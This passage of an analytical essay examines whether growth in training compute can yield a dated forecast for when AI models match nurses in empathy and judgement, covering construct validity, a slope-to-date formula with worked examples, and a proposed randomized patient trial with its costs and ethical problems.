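Frey and Osborne revised their view in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). They accepted that language models had weakened the barrier to automation where people deal with each other through a screen, but expected it to hold up better for face-to-face work and long-standing relationships. This fits most of the evidence, because models have done best in written exchanges between strangers. On this view, answering a patient's message to a clinic about his results is now more exposed to automation than caring for the man on the ward, whom the nurse can see. The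 barrier may weaken further, but their argument gives no basis for estimating how quickly.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, publishes AI Capability Indicators that rate nine abilities, including social interaction, from 1 to 5, where 5 is equivalent to the full human range. In the June 2025 edition, which covers systems up to late 2024, experts put social interaction at level 2 and language at level 3. Level 2 in social interaction means that systems can pick up basic social signals, detect emotion from tone and context, remember events and adapt slightly to experience.

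The OECD's low rating for social interaction is consistent with models having already outscored people on emotional intelligence tests. The OECD's scale also covers robots and physical expression, and the written tests supplied the cues that a nurse has to notice for herself. The rating also can't be extrapolated, because the levels are ranks and the step from 2 to 3 may be far easier than the step from 4 to 5. A rise to level 3 in the next edition would give a forecaster no basis for expecting level 5 two editions later.

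### What a dated forecast needs

To get from growth in compute to a date for empathy or judgement, a forecaster needs:

1. a valid measure of the skill;
2. a human standard on the same measure;
3. a stable relation between compute and that measure;
4. successful predictions for models that weren't used to work out the relation;
5. evidence that people are better off when the measure goes up.

The forecast fails if any of these items is missing. If there is no human standard, a rising trend in machine performance can't show when machines will match people. Without the last item, the forecast gives only the date of a test result.

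A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the ability it is named after. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so they infer it from many answers and check whether the inference is sound. Scores on an empathy test should agree with other measures of empathy, agree less with measures of other abilities such as vocabulary, and predict how a person or a model treats people. The first check failed for a model trained with simulated users, which improved a lot on one empathy test but very little on another.

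Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies this idea to AI. Developers often treat a score on a mathematics test as if it were mathematical ability. But the model may have seen the questions in training, some of the answers in the key may be wrong, and just changing the names in a problem can shift the score. More tests help, because some of these errors average out. The usual way to combine them is a latent factor model, which explains a set of test scores by a smaller number of hidden abilities. In simplified form, for each test:

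score = weight × ability + measurement error

Extracting a common ability from test scores works reasonably well for people. But language models differ greatly in size, and larger ones tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns found that the "ability" extracted from their scores often just tracks model size. For example, a researcher might give ten models an empathy test, a grammar test and a history quiz. Scores on all three rise with size, so the method finds one strong common factor. If she calls that factor social intelligence and plots it against compute, she gets a straight line, but she has plotted size against compute. She would get the same line if the empathy test measured only fluency in English.

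Kearns's alternative adds a second equation:

ability = effect of size + whatever size doesn't explain

The analysis can then treat size as an influence on an ability rather than as the ability itself, and the first equation still allows for errors in the tests. On results from a public leaderboard, Kearns's model separated the abilities more clearly than a latent factor model, and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than a method based on scaling laws. The data came from language and reasoning puzzles, so nobody knows yet which social abilities such an analysis would find. The method also can't make up for a bad set of tests. If every empathy test rewards long, polite replies, it will reliably measure length and politeness rather than empathy.

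The relation between compute and the measure has to hold beyond the range where researchers observed it. Ziems and colleagues' estimates for much larger models depend on this at both steps, from compute to loss and from loss to accuracy. The best check is to publish a prediction for a larger model before testing that model. A curve may fit ten old models because a researcher tried several curves and kept the best one, but she can't pick a curve to match a score nobody has seen.

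Linking compute to benefits for people is possible in principle. Ziems and colleagues cite work by Ali Merali, who found that when people work with a language model, their earnings rise in a regular way with the compute used to train it. Earnings are a real benefit and easy to measure, but nobody has linked compute to outcomes for frightened patients in the same way.

### Turning a slope into a date

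Suppose someone had all five items. The date would then follow from a short formula:

years = (gap ÷ points gained per tenfold increase in compute) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in compute)

This example again uses an invented gap of 20 points between the best model and skilled palliative-care nurses; only the growth rates are real. With compute growing fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.43 years (1 ÷ log₁₀(5)). The gap would close in 5.7 years if each tenfold increase narrowed it by 5 points, and in 14.3 years if each narrowed it by 2 points.

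In the last column of the table, compute grows fivefold a year for four years. Spending then stops rising, so compute grows only through better chips, at 49% a year, and a tenfold increase takes 5.8 years.

| Effect of each tenfold increase | Extra compute needed | Steady fivefold growth | Slowdown after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| 2 points | 10 billion times | 14.3 years | 46 years |
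| Gains that level off 5 points short | No amount is enough | Never | Never |

The slowdown roughly doubles the wait in the first row and more than triples it in the second, because the wait for a slowly improving skill depends much more on what happens after the boom. The 14.3 years in the second row is also barely a forecast, because nobody should expect steady growth to deliver ten billion times the compute of today's largest training run, which is far beyond any existing plan.

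Small errors in the slope also cause large errors in the date. If researchers estimate 3 points per tenfold increase, give or take 2, the central estimate under steady growth is 9.5 years, but the range runs from 5.7 to 28.6 years. The range extends further on the late side because the number of years is calculated by dividing by the slope. Such data would support a forecast of "some time between the early 2030s and the mid-2050s, if growth continues", which is hardly more precise than the experts' forecasts.

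The date also depends on which people the model is compared with. If the best nurses score 10 points above skilled ones, a model that gains 2 points per tenfold increase in computing power would take 21.5 years to match the best nurses, compared with 14.3 years for skilled ones. The same model might have been ahead of the average adult for years.

All this assumes that only compute changes. If a better method of post-training immediately added 10 points, it would halve the remaining gap and cut the 14.3 years to about 7. A forecast based on compute alone can therefore be much too late as well as much too early.

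### A trial that could supply the slope

A hospital and a developer could design a study to measure how performance with real patients changes with training compute. They would need several models that differ in training compute and as little else as possible. Five might do, trained on the same collection of text with 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The developer would tune the settings for each size, then post-train all five with the same examples and rewards. The study would also have to fix inference compute, because a small model that reasoned for longer might outperform a larger one and hide the effect of training compute.

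Real patients waiting for test results would agree in advance to talk by text to a helper who could see their records, and a computer would randomly assign each patient to one of the five models or a palliative-care nurse. One group of nurses would have as much time as they wanted and another would have an ordinary night's workload, giving two human standards for comparison. Another group of patients would get whatever the ward normally offers. Without this group, a tie between nurses and machines could mean that neither had made any difference, as may have happened with the written feedback on online therapy exercises.

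Interviewers would call the patients after a week, a month and six months, without knowing who had helped whom. They would find out:

- whether the patient had understood what he was told, compared with the record;
- how distressed he was, and how he had slept;
- whether he had kept his appointments and felt able to make decisions;
- whether, looking back, he had been told too much, too little or at the wrong time.

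Separately, experienced nurses and former patients would read the conversations with any clues to the helper's identity removed. Measurement can't settle part of the skill, such as whether to tell this man tonight, and the researchers shouldn't force the readers' opinions about it into one answer key. They could instead report how often each helper made a choice that none of the readers would defend. A machine that made defensible choices as often as the nurses did would match them in the only sense that anyone could check, but this wouldn't show that it felt anything for the patients.

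The number of patients depends on the slope the researchers hope to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of *b* standard deviations per tenfold increase, the usual approximation is:

patients per model ≈ 8 / (*S* × *b*²)

*S* measures the models' spread as the sum of the squared distances between each model and their average, counted in tenfold steps. For these five models it is 2.5. If *b* is 0.1, each model needs about 320 patients, for a total of 1,600 before adding the human groups and allowing for dropouts. That is half as many as a comparison of two models one tenfold step apart would need, because spreading the models out makes a slope easier to detect. But extra patients can't make up for having only five models. If one model had a quirk, such as apologising constantly, it could distort the slope however many patients were tested.

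The researchers would predict the largest model's results from those of the other four, and publish the prediction before anyone analysed the actual results. The forecast from computing power would gain real support if the patients' results improved steadily with computing power, the largest model's results matched the prediction, and the benefit lasted at least six months. The researchers could then put the slope and the remaining gap to the nurses into the formula. Data covering two tenfold increases in computing power would justify forecasting over perhaps two or three more, but not ten.

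Several results would count against a forecast based on computing power. Performance might stay flat as compute grows, or level off between the two largest models. Test scores might rise while patients did no better, which would mean the tests were measuring something else. Average results might improve while the number of serious failures, such as telling someone with cancer that his scan was clear, stayed the same. Researchers should count those failures separately, because a small improvement in everybody's sleep could easily outweigh them in an average. If a change in post-training helped more than a hundredfold increase in compute did, machines might still match nurses soon, but nobody could predict the date from hardware growth.

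The hardest ethical problem comes from the smaller models. The researchers need weak models to estimate a slope, but they can't leave a frightened person alone with one they expect to do badly. They could begin with easier cases, such as patients who are nervous about a routine procedure, and have a nurse check each reply before it is sent. Her corrections would protect the patients but also hide the differences between models. The researchers could keep the original drafts and count how often she corrected them, but this would measure only the errors, not how they would have affected patients. Evidence about the weakest models and the most serious cases would therefore always be incomplete.

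Consent is difficult too. A hospital can't properly ask a man for consent at 2 a.m., just after he has had frightening news, so it would have to ask on admission, when he can't know what he'll want to hear. Lying to patients about whether a person or a machine is replying would help separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label, but the trial is partly about trust. Telling everyone that the helper might be either is more honest, though some patients would spend the conversation trying to guess which it is.

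Computing for the five models would cost about $140 million at roughly the price per operation of today's leading training runs, more than any hospital or university could afford. A developer could pay, or might already have suitable models, but it would have an interest in the result, so independent researchers would need to hold the data and the right to publish. Developers also often keep their training compute secret, and the trial is useless without that figure.

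Follow-up would also be difficult because many people with pancreatic cancer die within six months of diagnosis. The patients who answer the last call would be healthier than the original group, and the night on the ward may have mattered least to them. The researchers could ask relatives instead, with the patient's permission. A wife may remember well whether her husband had time to say what he wanted to say, even if no one on the ward knew then that he was asking for that time.
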